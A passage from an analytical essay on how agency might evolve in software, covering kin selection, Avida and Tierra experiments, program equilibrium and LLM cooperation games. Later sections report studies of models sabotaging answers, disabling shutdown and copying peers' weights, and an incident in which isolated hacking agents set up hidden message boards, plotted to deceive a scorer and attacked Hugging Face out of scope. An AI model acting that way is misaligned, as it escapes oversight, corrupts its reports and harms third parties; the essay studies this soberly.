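This makes it hard for helping to start in a well-mixed population, but it is easier if relatives stay close together. If 50% of a helper's meetings are with other helpers, but only 10% of a non-helper's are, then *r* is 0.4. With the same loss to the helper and gain to the recipient, a program could then help every program it met and still do better than a non-helper, without recognising any of them. Programs whose copies land in neighbouring memory would have this advantage, though it can vanish if the neighbours they help take the space their own copies need.

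Forgery is a problem for helpers that rely on a tag. Against a non-helper that carries the same tag, *f* equals *t*, so the left side of the inequality is zero and helping loses no matter how common helpers are.

### Testing the rule on evolving robots and programs

Biologists can rarely measure the exact costs and benefits of helping among animals, but they can set both in a simulation. In *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) simulated groups of robots that foraged for food and could share the benefit with the rest of their group. Small neural networks controlled the robots and evolved over hundreds of generations. The researchers varied the ratio of cost to benefit and the relatedness within groups, and Hamilton's rule accurately predicted the minimum relatedness at which altruism evolved. This was a demanding test because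 a single mutation in a neural network can change several behaviours at once, which Hamilton's original derivation did not account for.

In *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*, Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2011) had digital organisms in Avida compete using different ways of recognising whom to help. Some helped close kin, others helped programs whose code was more similar to their own than kinship alone would predict, and others helped programs they could identify with certainty as carriers of the gene for altruism. Biologists call this last method a green beard, after Richard Dawkins's imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them kind to others who have one. Selection always favoured the most accurate method available.

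When all the green beards used the same mark, however, the amount of help they gave did not increase over time. A program that gave very little carried the same mark as a generous one and received just as much help. Generosity increased stably only when any mutation that changed the amount of help also changed the mark. A program therefore has to recognise how much another program helps, as well as whether it helps.

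In another experiment in Avida, programs came to depend on each other. In *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor and shifts in individuality*, Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues (2012) evolved groups of genetically identical programs and penalised programs for switching between tasks. As the penalty rose, more of the groups evolved a division of labour. Programs used messages or their position in the group to divide up the tasks, and some passed partly finished work to others. When the penalty was high, many programs could no longer do their tasks alone.

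Nobody wrote these strategies, but the researchers did make whole groups reproduce as units. Likewise, the robots were given an opportunity to share, and the altruists in Avida were given a choice of ways to pick their recipients. These experiments are therefore strong evidence about what selection produces when cooperation is possible, but only weak evidence about how often opportunities to cooperate would arise in software where nobody had arranged them.

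### Programs that read each other's code

Programs, unlike animals, can read each other's full instructions before deciding whether to cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, two programs each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each program therefore scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does.

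Moshe Tennenholtz showed in *Program Equilibrium* (2004) that cooperation can be stable even in a single round if the programs can read each other. For example, a program can cooperate if the other's text is identical to its own and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, they get 2 points each. If one switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the switcher gets at most 1 point, so neither has a reason to switch. The program's entire text works like a tag that a cheat cannot copy without becoming a cooperator.

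But exact matching is brittle. An extra space or a renamed variable makes two otherwise identical programs defect, and a copying error would do the same. With one error per 200 instructions copied, two direct copies of the same 80-instruction program would match only about 45% of the time.

Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced matching with proof. Their program FairBot looks for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Two FairBots might seem to wait for each other forever, but Löb's theorem gets them out of this. The theorem applies to a formal system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" about some particular statement, and it guarantees that the system can also prove the statement itself. The argument then goes:

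1. Take the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If it has a proof, each FairBot will find the proof and cooperate, which makes the statement true.
3. The formal system can prove step 2, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove the statement.
4. Both FairBots find that proof and cooperate.

Two FairBots can therefore cooperate even if different people wrote them in different ways. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, if the formal system proves only true things. Its main drawback is the computation it needs to search for proofs. The original result assumed unlimited time, but Andrew Critch later proved a version for programs with limited computation.

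Caspar Oesterheld found a simpler method in *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019). His program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies what the opponent does. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates outright and the others copy it. At 5%, this takes about 20 levels of simulation on average. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates only 5% of the time.

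Evolution could most plausibly produce the method that compares short stretches of code, since Tierra's programs already searched each other for patterns. A search for proofs is far more elaborate, and simulation takes a small program a lot of time. All three methods also assume that a program runs the code it shows. A cheat could show its neighbours one program and run another, unless something like a trusted operating system prevented this. Language-model agents have a further problem, because nobody can currently prove much about what a model will do by reading its weights.

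### How a group becomes one individual

Programs can cooperate a great deal and still be separate individuals. When food is scarce, free-living amoebae of the slime mould *Dictyostelium* gather into a slug that moves as one body and then grows a stalk and spores. After the spores disperse, the amoebae live separately again and may join different partners next time. Pea aphids, by contrast, pass the bacteria they depend on to their offspring, so host and bacteria form a single line of descent.

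Wilmsen and Kost (2026), in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, separate whether the parts work as a single physiological system from whether they evolve as a single lineage. The slime mould's slug does only the first, while the aphid and its bacteria do both, which completes a transition in individuality. On their account, a group that works as one system probably comes to evolve as one lineage through reliable joint inheritance. Regular mixing of partners brings in genetic differences, which create conflicts of interest.

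How a group reproduces can determine whether conflict inside it keeps growing. Suppose one program in a hundred is a cheat that leaves twice as many copies per cycle as the others. The ratio of cheats to cooperators doubles every cycle, so cheats are the majority after seven. If the group splits in half after three cycles, both halves start with about 7.5% cheats, and that share keeps rising. But if every new group grows from a single program, about 7.5% of the new groups contain only cheats, and the rest contain none until a new mutation occurs. Selection among groups can then eliminate the groups of cheats. Most animals pass through a single cell in each generation, and Wilmsen and Kost note a similar bottleneck in insect colonies.

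Wilmsen and Kost found no biological case in which parts shared one lineage but stayed physiologically independent. They suggest that parts may always have to depend on each other before their lineages can merge. Software may not have to follow that order. A disk image copies hundreds of independent programs together, and the macro virus Cebu carried other people's macros along with its own. Programs copied together for long enough might evolve to depend on each other.

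In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey describes the result of a transition in individuality as a shared reproductive fate. Biologists usually distinguish transitions among relatives, such as the cells that formed the first multicellular organisms, from those among unrelated partners, such as the two microbes that formed the first complex cell. Rainey adds a third kind, which he calls autogenic, in which a lineage produces a new component itself and then incorporates it into its own reproduction.

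Components produced within a lineage can also escape. Some cancers of dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish spread from animal to animal and have become lineages in their own right. Under the right ecological conditions, cheating can instead help a group to reproduce. Rainey describes experiments on microbes in which mutant cells that had exploited a group ended up serving it rather like eggs or spores.

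Rainey applies the idea to people and AI, which he acknowledges is speculative. He considers AI systems that never reproduce but change the conditions under which people do, AI lineages that reproduce and form partnerships with people, and AI systems that parents pass on to their children. Only the last two could produce a joint lineage of people and machines. His test for a new individual is whether the combination itself has parents and offspring that resemble each other. A company doesn't normally pass this test, but it might if an AI system containing its routines and training methods could be copied to new sites and recruit staff there. The parts of a new individual typically lose much of their autonomy, and Rainey warns that building the AI would not guarantee that people stayed in charge.

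Digital evolution has so far produced parts of the transition from separate programs to a group that acts as one, but has not completed it on its own. Tierra's 61-instruction hosts needed similar neighbours to reproduce, but each still copied itself rather than the group. The specialised programs in Avida came closer because their groups did reproduce, but only because the experimenters had set the system up that way.

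### Language models in a donor game

Language models can cooperate through reputation, without being related. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested whether such cooperation would develop over generations. Twelve agents, all using the same model, each started with 10 units of a resource. In every round, one agent in each pair decided how much to give the other, which received twice that amount. No two agents met more than once, so a generous agent could not expect its partner to repay it. But donors learned how their partner had behaved before, so they could reward agents that had been generous to others.

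After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies, wrote their own, and joined the next generation. Over ten generations, societies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better than societies of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which did better than those of GPT-4o. When agents could spend resources to punish others, only Claude's societies improved. Results differed between runs of the same model, so small differences at the start may have had large effects.

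In theory, reputation can support generosity here. A strategy of helping only those with a good record can resist simple cheats when *qb* > *c*, where *q* is the chance of knowing the other's record, *b* is what the recipient gains and *c* is what the donor gives up. In this game *b* is twice *c*, so *q* has to be above one half. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule, with *q* in place of relatedness. But when no cheats are around, agents that give to everyone do just as well, and if these agents become common, cheats can invade. Vallinder and Hughes found that Claude's strategies increasingly took account of how a recipient had treated others and what sort of agents those others were, which is one way to address this weakness.

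This is evolution in a breeder scenario, with text as the inherited material. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from selection, because the models can produce sensible strategies without it and were trained on a great deal of text about fairness and punishment. The models are long out of date, so their ranking is mostly of historical interest.

A similar question arose about a later experiment, in which pairs of language models tried to choose the same name for something and shared conventions spread through the group. Barrie and Törnberg argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* that the models were reproducing the usual outcome of a well-known game from their training data. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to “Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage”*, accept that contamination from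 training data is an important concern, but argue that groups of models can still organise themselves in ways that researchers can study. Both sides could be partly right. A model may have learned from its training data that players in such games end up agreeing, but not which name they will choose, so the group would still have to settle on one by interacting.

### Models that protect other models

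*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models sometimes act to keep other models running. The researchers told each of eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, about its past interactions with another model, but never asked it to protect that model. All eight sometimes did so anyway, for example by introducing errors into their answers, disabling a shutdown process or copying the other model's weights elsewhere. They protected even peers they recognised as uncooperative, but protected cooperative ones more often, in up to 99% of cases. They also protected themselves more when a peer was present.

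The effect of past cooperation looks like reciprocity, but a peer about to be shut down has little chance to return a favour. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggested that models may have learned from human writing to protect others, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents or even something like solidarity with other AIs.

*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, confirmed the main findings in five of the models, including the effect of the relationship with the peer. It then replaced the AI peer with a human employee who might lose their job. The models' protection of the human did not differ significantly from their protection of the AI. This counts against a special loyalty among AIs and fits a general reluctance to let others come to harm, which is common in the text that models learn from. The test could have missed a small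 difference.

Hamilton's rule suggests a further comparison, more relevant to evolution, in which researchers could vary whether the peer was an identical copy, a close relative from the same company or an unrelated model, while keeping its history and behaviour the same. A preference for copies would at least be something selection could build on. Equal concern for everyone would not spread by kin selection in a well-mixed population, because rivals would get as much help as relatives.

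### The Hugging Face incident

The largest known case of unauthorised cooperation among language-model agents occurred in July 2026. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from each other. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and roughly 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes an investigation at OpenAI's offices by two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

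ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets are impossible to break into by the required method. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat, and some noticed that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. One posted a request for help, and within hours more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board. Over the following days they sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They believed that an automated scorer would examine how they reached their answers, although as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was not using a scorer that checked this. The agents worked together to deceive the scorer they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for information about how it worked.

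The agents divided up the work and developed customs as they went along. Some acted as coordinators and assigned tasks to others, who delegated parts of them. Agents could ask others to hold off from a shared resource or veto a plan, but this did not always work. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal, received none and went ahead. After a case of mistaken identity, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically so that others could check who had sent them. At least 19 published keys, though one agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

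Customs also spread from agent to agent. One agent created a personal inbox that nobody used. Another had the same idea a few hours later and told others about it, and a third copied it after seeing an inbox in use. A later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the custom of signing messages. Because the board preserved customs after the agents that started them had stopped running, later agents could inherit them without any agent reproducing.

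Some agents risked failing their own task to help the rest. They might let others use their run for an experiment that could crash it, or leave a program behind to report on the scoring after they had finished, when they could no longer benefit. Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding. But the agents making these sacrifices often had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left, and told at least one that it had already ruined its chances. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated before concluding, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." Another dropped a planned experiment because the risk to its own task outweighed the likely benefit to the others.

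### Common interest, shared training and shared instructions

Common interest explains much of this. The investigators had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment, allowing several reasons per agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Getting information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution to their task or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
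| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours | 21 |

Nearly all the agents sought information that would help both themselves and the group, and one agent's use of it did not leave less for the others. Cooperation is easy under those conditions. Ranking the agents and letting only the best one succeed would have been a harder test of cooperation.

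Shared training could explain why agents were so ready to help when they had nothing to gain. About 95% of those involved were instances of one unreleased OpenAI model, so a disposition to help in one would be present in nearly all. One OpenAI researcher said that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. The investigation did not follow this up. Identical weights alone wouldn't make agents helpful, since the instances could just as well all be selfish. High relatedness makes it easier for selection to favour helping, but there still has to be a selection process.

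Shared training also makes repeated behaviour less surprising. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* reports that OpenAI unknowingly wiped an earlier message board, and that agents found another way to communicate within two days. Similar models facing similar obstacles probably found similar solutions independently, rather than regrouping. OpenAI started new runs after the wipe, and the agent that set up the main new board knew nothing of an earlier one.

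Selection could have played a part during training. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May. If this raised their scores, training might have strengthened the habit. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so this is conjecture. During the incident itself, no agent left more copies by cooperating, and the group did not reproduce. In Wilmsen and Kost's terms, the group was at most a gathering of separate units. It worked very effectively as a team but had not begun a transition in individuality.

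The evidence on why the agents acted as they did is less reliable than the counts of agents and messages. The investigators had six days and more material than people could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the incident. They caught it making errors and uncritically adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they did not check the classification of the agents' reasons in detail.

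### Whether the agents went rogue

People disagree about whether to describe such incidents as AI going rogue. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* covers both views, mainly in discussing a separate British test in which agents took unauthorised actions on the internet. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks that talk of going rogue obscures the decisions of the people who gave agents such tasks and such access. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, emphasises that agents using models from several companies repeatedly chose methods their operators had not authorised.

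Mitchell's point fits the origin of the Hugging Face attack well. OpenAI gave the agents hacking tasks, many of them impossible, and their goal of getting a passing score came from those tasks. But the instructions told agents to use only one method. Many agents noted in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, and most continued anyway. At least one refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real person. So the agents could recognise the limits and sometimes respected them, and Hobbhahn is right that describing them as doing what they were asked is incomplete.

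The sacrifices don't fit either description well. OpenAI had asked each agent to complete its own task, and an agent that gave up its own chances in order to give others information was no longer doing that. It may have treated a message from another agent as a new instruction, or applied a habit of collaboration from training. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same board and impossible tasks, but telling them that messages from other agents carry no authority. If the agents still gave up their own tasks to help others, obedience to those messages would be a much less convincing explanation.

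## Which capacities would help evolving software most?

No single capacity helps most in every environment. Software must copy itself reliably and get computing power before it can accumulate anything else. After that, the most useful capacity is whichever one prevents the largest loss of copies. Of the three capacities examined so far, threat response is the strongest candidate to come early, because simple defences need little machinery and help even a program that has neither of the other two. Self-nonself discrimination mostly makes defence and cooperation more accurate, and both can start without it.

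### Where a lineage loses copies

Suppose that a program starts *n* copies, that a fraction *q* of them work, and that a fraction *s* of the working copies survive long enough to copy themselves. If each program lives for one cycle, the lineage grows in every cycle by a factor of

```
w = n q s
```

Gathering resources raises *n*, accurate copying raises *q*, and defence raises *s*. Help from others can raise any of the three, but it leaves the helper worse off.

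If an 80-instruction program makes one copying error per 200 instructions and every error is fatal, the fraction of its copies that work, *q*, is about 0.67. If it starts two copies per cycle and 2% of the working copies die early, it leaves about 1.31 surviving copies per cycle, *w*. A perfect defence that used no resources would raise *w* by only 2%, while perfect copying would raise it by 49%. But if parasites kill half of the working copies, *w* falls to 0.67 and the lineage shrinks towards extinction. Perfect copying would then only keep its numbers steady, whereas a perfect defence would double *w* to 1.34.

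This formula has no term for telling self from non-self. That ability raises *w* only if the program uses it, for example to attack foreign code, help relatives or avoid its own copies. When a program's copies already occupy half of the places it could write to, writing at random wastes half its attempts. If checking took no time, a program that skipped its copies would occupy twice as many new places. The Morris worm used its tag for roughly this purpose.

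### Eight capacities and four tests

The main alternatives to the three capacities are reliable copying, memory, resource gathering, prediction and deception. Four criteria help to compare these capacities: whether agency requires the capacity by definition, whether it helps a lineage that lacks the others, how early it appears in digital evolution, and how little machinery it needs.

The answer to the definitional test depends on whose definition one uses. Barandiaran and colleagues require a system to make its own boundary and regulate its dealings with its surroundings, but not to recognise its copies or help anyone. Newman, Benítez and colleagues, in *Agency in the Evolutionary Transition to Multicellularity*, list five properties of biological agency:

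- marking itself off from its environment and rebuilding that boundary;
- a drive to maintain and repair itself;
- exploring, and reacting to disturbances in more than one way;
- entering into relations with other agents;
- doing things on its own initiative that have no established connection with survival.

This list includes telling self from non-self and comes close to including threat response. Cooperation is only one of the relations the list allows, since agents can also be enemies. Newman and colleagues add that all five are tendencies that an agent need not always display.

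| Capacity | Required by definition? | Helps by itself? | How early in digital evolution? | Least machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-nonself discrimination | Yes for Newman and colleagues; not as recognition on the 2009 account | A little, by avoiding wasted copies | Spreads in Avida when experimenters provide a way to sense relatives | A tag and a search for it |
| Threat response | Nearly, on both accounts | Yes, if danger is common | Soon after parasites in Tierra, as fixed resistance | No extra code for some fixed defences |
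| Cooperation | No | Yes, if neighbours are usually relatives | After the parasites in Tierra; readily in Avida when experimenters provide the opportunity | Very little, if help goes to everyone nearby |
| Reliable copying | No | Yes, and the others cannot accumulate without it | First | One byte to dozens, depending on the language |
| Memory | No | Only if the past is a guide to what comes next | Avida provides storage, and organisms evolve uses for it | One bit |
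| Resource gathering | In practice, for anything that has to maintain itself | Yes | From the start, as competition for memory and processor time | Almost none in a simulator; money and accounts on the internet |
| Prediction | Only on functional definitions | Yes, if reliable signs precede harm or gain | Later than simple reactions to a cue | A crude model of what leads to what |
| Deception | No | Only if others react to signals | Fairly early, as cheats | A forged tag |

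Reliable copying does best on the last three tests, although a lineage that copied itself perfectly would stop evolving. Reliable copying does not contribute to agency by itself.

At first, a program has less need for its own memory because inherited code already preserves what worked for its ancestors. It needs memory when conditions change within its lifetime. This memory can be very crude. *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (Levin, 2019) describes slime moulds that learn to cross a bridge of salt to reach a reward and store the memory as salt in their bodies.

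Deception works only on a party that can tell one thing from another. A forged tag has no effect if nothing reads tags, and the Avida organisms that stopped copying during Ofria's test benefited only because he was deleting fast copiers. The deceived party can be a person, so deception may evolve in software before the software can recognise anything as its own.

### Johnson's levels of immunity

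Several researchers have proposed an order in which such capacities arise. Norman Johnson, who runs the website Collective Science, arranges the evolution of immunity in six levels:

| Level | What it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; there is no boundary between self and environment | A state before any self exists |
| 1 | A barrier that keeps other things out | A physical boundary |
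| 2a | Fixed recognition of threats | A virus scanner with a list of signatures |
| 2b | Learned defence against new threats, using a self-model | The vertebrate immune system |
| 3a | Collective defence with pre-programmed responses | Social insects |
| 3b | Collective defence that adapts, using a shared self-model | Human institutions |

He argues that immunity drives evolution and is more than a by-product of it. His evidence is a set of parallels between organisms, computer security and societies, which can suggest an order but cannot test it. Collective Science's *Publications, Preprints, and Reports* describes the underlying paper as a prepublication.

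Several lineages may have reached a higher level without the lower ones, which would count against the sequence. Copiers in the random-byte soups multiplied and competed even though any program could overwrite them. Bacteria that store viral DNA learn specific defences without anything like a model of themselves. Social insects defend their colonies together but lack the vertebrate immune system that illustrates level 2b. The levels seem more useful as a list of defences than as a path every lineage must take.

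For the collective levels, Johnson also relies on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Collective Science's *Case Study* claims that the agents quickly formed a group identity opposed to humans, founded a religion and developed encryption to avoid human monitoring. It concludes that they repeated in days what took social organisms 550 million years.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) found that people were behind most of the stories that had made Moltbook famous. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, so an agent posts in a steady rhythm unless a person prompts it. Even posts made without human prompting would be weak evidence for Johnson's sequence, since the agents could have learned such behaviour from human writing.

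### Levin's scale of goals

Levin defines a self by the goals it can pursue. Its boundary is set by the most distant events, in space and time, that it can measure and try to influence. A tick responds to what is right next to it and remembers little. A dog remembers much more but cannot care about what will happen in two weeks, while people plan decades ahead and for places they will never visit.

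He suggests that this reach grew in stages. The first goal was homeostasis, keeping some internal quantity within bounds. Extra steps between sensing and acting then let a system keep traces of past events, and this memory let it anticipate problems as well as react to them.

Levin's most striking evidence concerns cancer. Cells in a body exchange electrical signals, and Levin interprets cancer as what happens when a cell's self shrinks from the whole body to the single cell. On this view, a cancer cell is no more selfish than a healthy cell, which also serves itself but belongs to a larger self. If he is right, disrupting communication between cells should trigger cancer and restoring it should suppress cancer. Levin reports tadpole experiments that fit both predictions. Changing the voltage of one group of cells made normal pigment cells invasive without genetic damage, and the opposite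 change stopped human cancer genes from causing tumours.

These experiments support the idea that communication between cells helps hold a body together. They do not test whether homeostasis came before memory and anticipation. Voltage could also affect cells through ordinary chemical pathways without changing their goals. If cells cut off from these signals kept serving the body as before, that would count against Levin's account. So would a lineage that evolved memory or anticipation before homeostasis, since it would contradict the order he proposes.

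If Levin is right that the exchange of information determines where a self ends, communication between programs could create a common boundary before any program learned to recognise it. This idea is harder to extend from bodies to looser groups. Most groups are not units of selection, and no single place in them receives the rewards, so it is unclear whether they can learn as individuals do. Watson and Levin (2023) discuss this problem in *The Collective Intelligence of Evolution and Development* and argue that the difference between groups and individuals is less sharp than it looks.

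Levin's scale also applies to engineered systems, but it measures how far a system's goals extend, regardless of whose goals they are. A language-model agent working on a user's ten-year plan would score high on the time dimension even if it had nothing of its own to regulate.

### Good and bad for the organism

Roli and Kauffman (2020), in *Emergence of Organisms*, start with the ability to tell what is good or bad for the organism. Following the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, they explain this ability in terms of essential variables that must stay within certain limits. An organism also needs sensors and means of action that can evolve, and its way of choosing actions must be able to change along with them. They think memory "might not be strictly required", though most harder tasks need it.

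They add that artificial organisms would have to live in the physical world. A simulator's programmer has defined every property of every object in it, so someone could in principle list all of an object's uses, which nobody could do for a real screwdriver. On this view, Tierra and Avida cannot show the kind of novelty that life does, even when they surprise the people who run them. Software on the open internet is harder to classify, because people keep adding things to its environment that the software's designers never modelled.

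Roli and Kauffman support their order with examples from biology and with thought experiments. In one, a cleaning robot runs into an obstacle and gets a dent. The dent happens to fit bumps on the floor near the charging sockets, so the robot now finds power faster. If the dent came from a mutation, it would spread to later generations. The example shows how a useless feature could become a sensor, but it doesn't show where the robot's standard of good and bad came from, since the robot already looked for power when it needed to.

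Tierra is a counterexample if the claim is about what a lineage needs to survive. Its hyper-parasites defeated parasites without evaluating anything, because selection had already eliminated the programs that did worse. The claim is much more plausible if it is about agency, because a program that distinguishes what is good for it from what is bad, and acts on the difference, has at least the beginnings of a norm of its own.

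Waser (2011), in *Architectural Requirements & Implications of Consciousness, Self, and "Free Will"*, proposes ranking systems on a "spectrum of self" instead of by intelligence. He expects a system's self and agency to determine how it acts once it can improve itself, and he rejects the assumption that a passive oracle would have much the same architecture as an active explorer with goals. His argument is conceptual and includes no measurements. It would fail if equally intelligent systems behaved alike regardless of differences in their selves. It also assumes that selves differ along one dimension, which is doubtful if capacities can occur separately.

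### The eight combinations

Each of the three capacities can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. The fates in the table are predictions, and most of the examples fit only approximately.

| Self-nonself | Threat response | Cooperation | Likely fate | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Spreads fast until something exploits it | Tierra's 80-instruction ancestor |
| Yes | No | No | Wastes fewer copies, but a forged tag can stop it | The Morris worm |
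| No | Yes | No | Survives dangers that give a recognisable sign | Avida organisms that stopped copying during a test |
| No | No | Yes | Does well among relatives and loses to cheats when strangers mix in | Simulated robots that shared food with their whole group |
| Yes | Yes | No | Protects itself well, but has to do everything alone | A hypothetical program that finds and repairs changes to its own code |
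| Yes | No | Yes | Aims its help well, but one effective parasite could destroy the whole group | Avida altruists that recognised other altruists |
| No | Yes | Yes | Protects whoever is nearby, which pays if they are relatives | Bacteria that kill themselves when a virus infects them |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardest to exploit, and the most expensive to run | A honeybee colony, whose guards turn strangers away |

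The suicidal bacteria are a debatable entry because they react to an invader, which is a kind of discrimination, but don't detect whether the neighbours they save are relatives. No evolved program clearly belongs in the last row.

The table suggests that a single spectrum of self is unlikely. There is no obvious way to decide whether the Morris worm, which recognised its copies but had no triggered defence, had more of a self than the Avida organisms, which had a triggered defence but recognised nothing as their own.

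### Does telling self from non-self come first?

Discrimination arguably comes first because it directs both defence and help. A program that cannot tell friend from enemy might attack its relatives and feed its parasites. If defence and help both depended on discrimination, the three rows of the table for programs that have defence, help or both without discrimination should be empty.

Tierra's hyper-parasites and the many-threaded warriors in Core War defended themselves without detecting an attacker or having a model of themselves. The robots that shared food didn't have to identify relatives, because the researchers had already put relatives in the same group.

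Suicidal altruism in Avida shows that help can begin without recognition. Some *E. coli* burst and release a toxin that kills unrelated neighbours, while their relatives are usually resistant and gain from the reduced competition. *More Bang For Your Buck* (Johnson, Strauss and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier work by Goings and colleagues, in which Avida organisms evolved to explode in this way although they could not communicate. This happened mostly when relatives lived close together.

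Johnson, Strauss and their team then let organisms evolve a sense of how many relatives surrounded them. An organism that uses it counts relatives in the 24 cells around it. If their share is below a threshold, the organism sets one of its registers to "true". A separate instruction reads the register and, if it is "true", makes the organism explode with a probability of 5%. With a threshold of 92%, for example, an organism may explode if at least two of the cells contain no relative. The register is a one-bit memory, which goes out of date if the organism waits too long before reading it.

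After 30,000 time steps, or about 3,000 generations, an organism typically used the sensing instruction about once, compared with 0.04 times for an instruction that did nothing. Altruists that could sense relatives killed more competitors per explosion and outcompeted those that could not.

The example only partly shows help without discrimination. In the 2014 experiments, the rules of the simulation made the toxin harmless to any organism whose code differed from the altruist's by three instructions or fewer, so the altruist did not have to recognise its relatives. Real bacteria have a similar advantage, since relatives usually share resistance to the toxin.

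Both the sensing and the exploding instructions could appear by mutation from the start, so we can't tell from the experiment which spread first. But sensing relatives would have been useless to an organism that never acted on the information. Discrimination may even tend to come last, since it often has to serve several purposes before it increases a program's output of copies overall. For example, a recognition routine might reduce that output by 10%, while better-aimed defence and better-aimed help each raise it by 6%. The program would then produce about 5% fewer copies than before with only one of these benefits, but about 1% more with both, because 1.06 × 1.06 × 0.9 is roughly 1.01.

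A weaker version of the hypothesis still holds. When strangers mix with relatives, programs that help indiscriminately increasingly help cheats, as the earlier recognition model showed, and programs that attack indiscriminately hit their relatives. Telling relatives from strangers then improves both defence and help, and a population that can't do so may be unable to keep either. This capacity could also come first where its main use is to avoid wasted copying, as in the Morris worm.

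### What removal experiments can show

Removing a capacity is a good way to find out how much it matters. Moreno and Ofria (2021) did this with single traits in *Exploring Evolved Multicellular Life Histories in a Open-Ended Digital Evolution System*. Their digital cells live on a grid, collect a resource and reproduce by replacing a neighbour. A cell can keep its offspring in its own group or expel it to start a new one, and the system lets cells recognise members of their group. Cells evolved to give more resources to group members than to outsiders, even when the members were not their direct relatives.

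Moreno and Ofria picked out strains with interesting behaviour, replaced the relevant instructions with ones that do nothing, and made the altered strain compete with the original. The original won all 20 contests after each of these removals, which they made in several different strains:

- messages between cells;
- sharing of resources;
- the ability to compare a cell's resources with its neighbours';
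- gene regulation, which switches parts of a cell's program on and off;
- the production of new groups from inside the old one.

One strain also arranged its groups in elaborate patterns, but removing the patterns revealed no disadvantage, which suggests that a striking behaviour need not have a function.

The win counts cannot rank the traits, because a strain could win 20 contests out of 20 whether its trait gave it 5% more copies or 500% more. Removing a trait also measures its benefit to a strain that has evolved to depend on it, which may be far greater than its benefit to a strain that had just acquired it. Because the system kept track of group membership, the experiments did not test how cells would fare without recognition.

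The altruism experiments in Avida come closer to comparing rows of the table, since they pitted altruists that could recognize their relatives against altruists that could not. But no experiment found so far has removed self-nonself discrimination, threat response and cooperation one at a time from the same evolving software and compared the results. One may exist, since work on digital evolution is scattered across many journals and conferences.

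Such an experiment looks feasible. Researchers could write all eight versions of one program and run each with and without parasites, and with offspring placed either nearby or at random, for a total of 32 conditions. Measuring growth rates, not just which version wins, would show how large each effect is and whether discrimination helps programs more if they already defend themselves or help others. A second set of runs could start from the version with no capacities and record which capacity spreads first.

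### The environment that favours each capacity

Until someone runs that experiment, the best answer is conditional:

- **In a closed world with few attackers,** reliable and fast copying matters most. Extra defences mainly make the program longer.
- **Where computing costs money,** resource gathering comes first. McCulloch, in a speculative post on the forum LessWrong, imagines agents that "die" when they run out of tokens, the units of text they pay to process. Profitable agents could then afford to multiply, whether or not they recognised or helped each other.
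- **Where attacks are common,** threat response matters most. Fixed defences may be enough against familiar attacks, but memory becomes valuable if attackers keep changing and a program can survive the first encounter.
- **Where relatives live among strangers and cheats,** self-nonself discrimination matters most, provided that programs already have defences or help to direct.
- **Where neighbours are relatives and some jobs are too big for one program,** cooperation matters most.
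- **Where reliable signs precede a change,** prediction does better than waiting for the damage to begin.
- **Where people or other programs delete whatever looks dangerous,** deception can be worth more than strength.

Reliable copying and resource gathering probably do the most to increase a lineage's numbers, but they don't give a program norms of its own. Threat response contributes more to agency, especially if damage can make the program stop copying and repair itself. Telling self from non-self could help the program identify what needs repair, and cooperation could extend repairs to a group, but neither would give the program anything to protect if it didn't already regulate itself.

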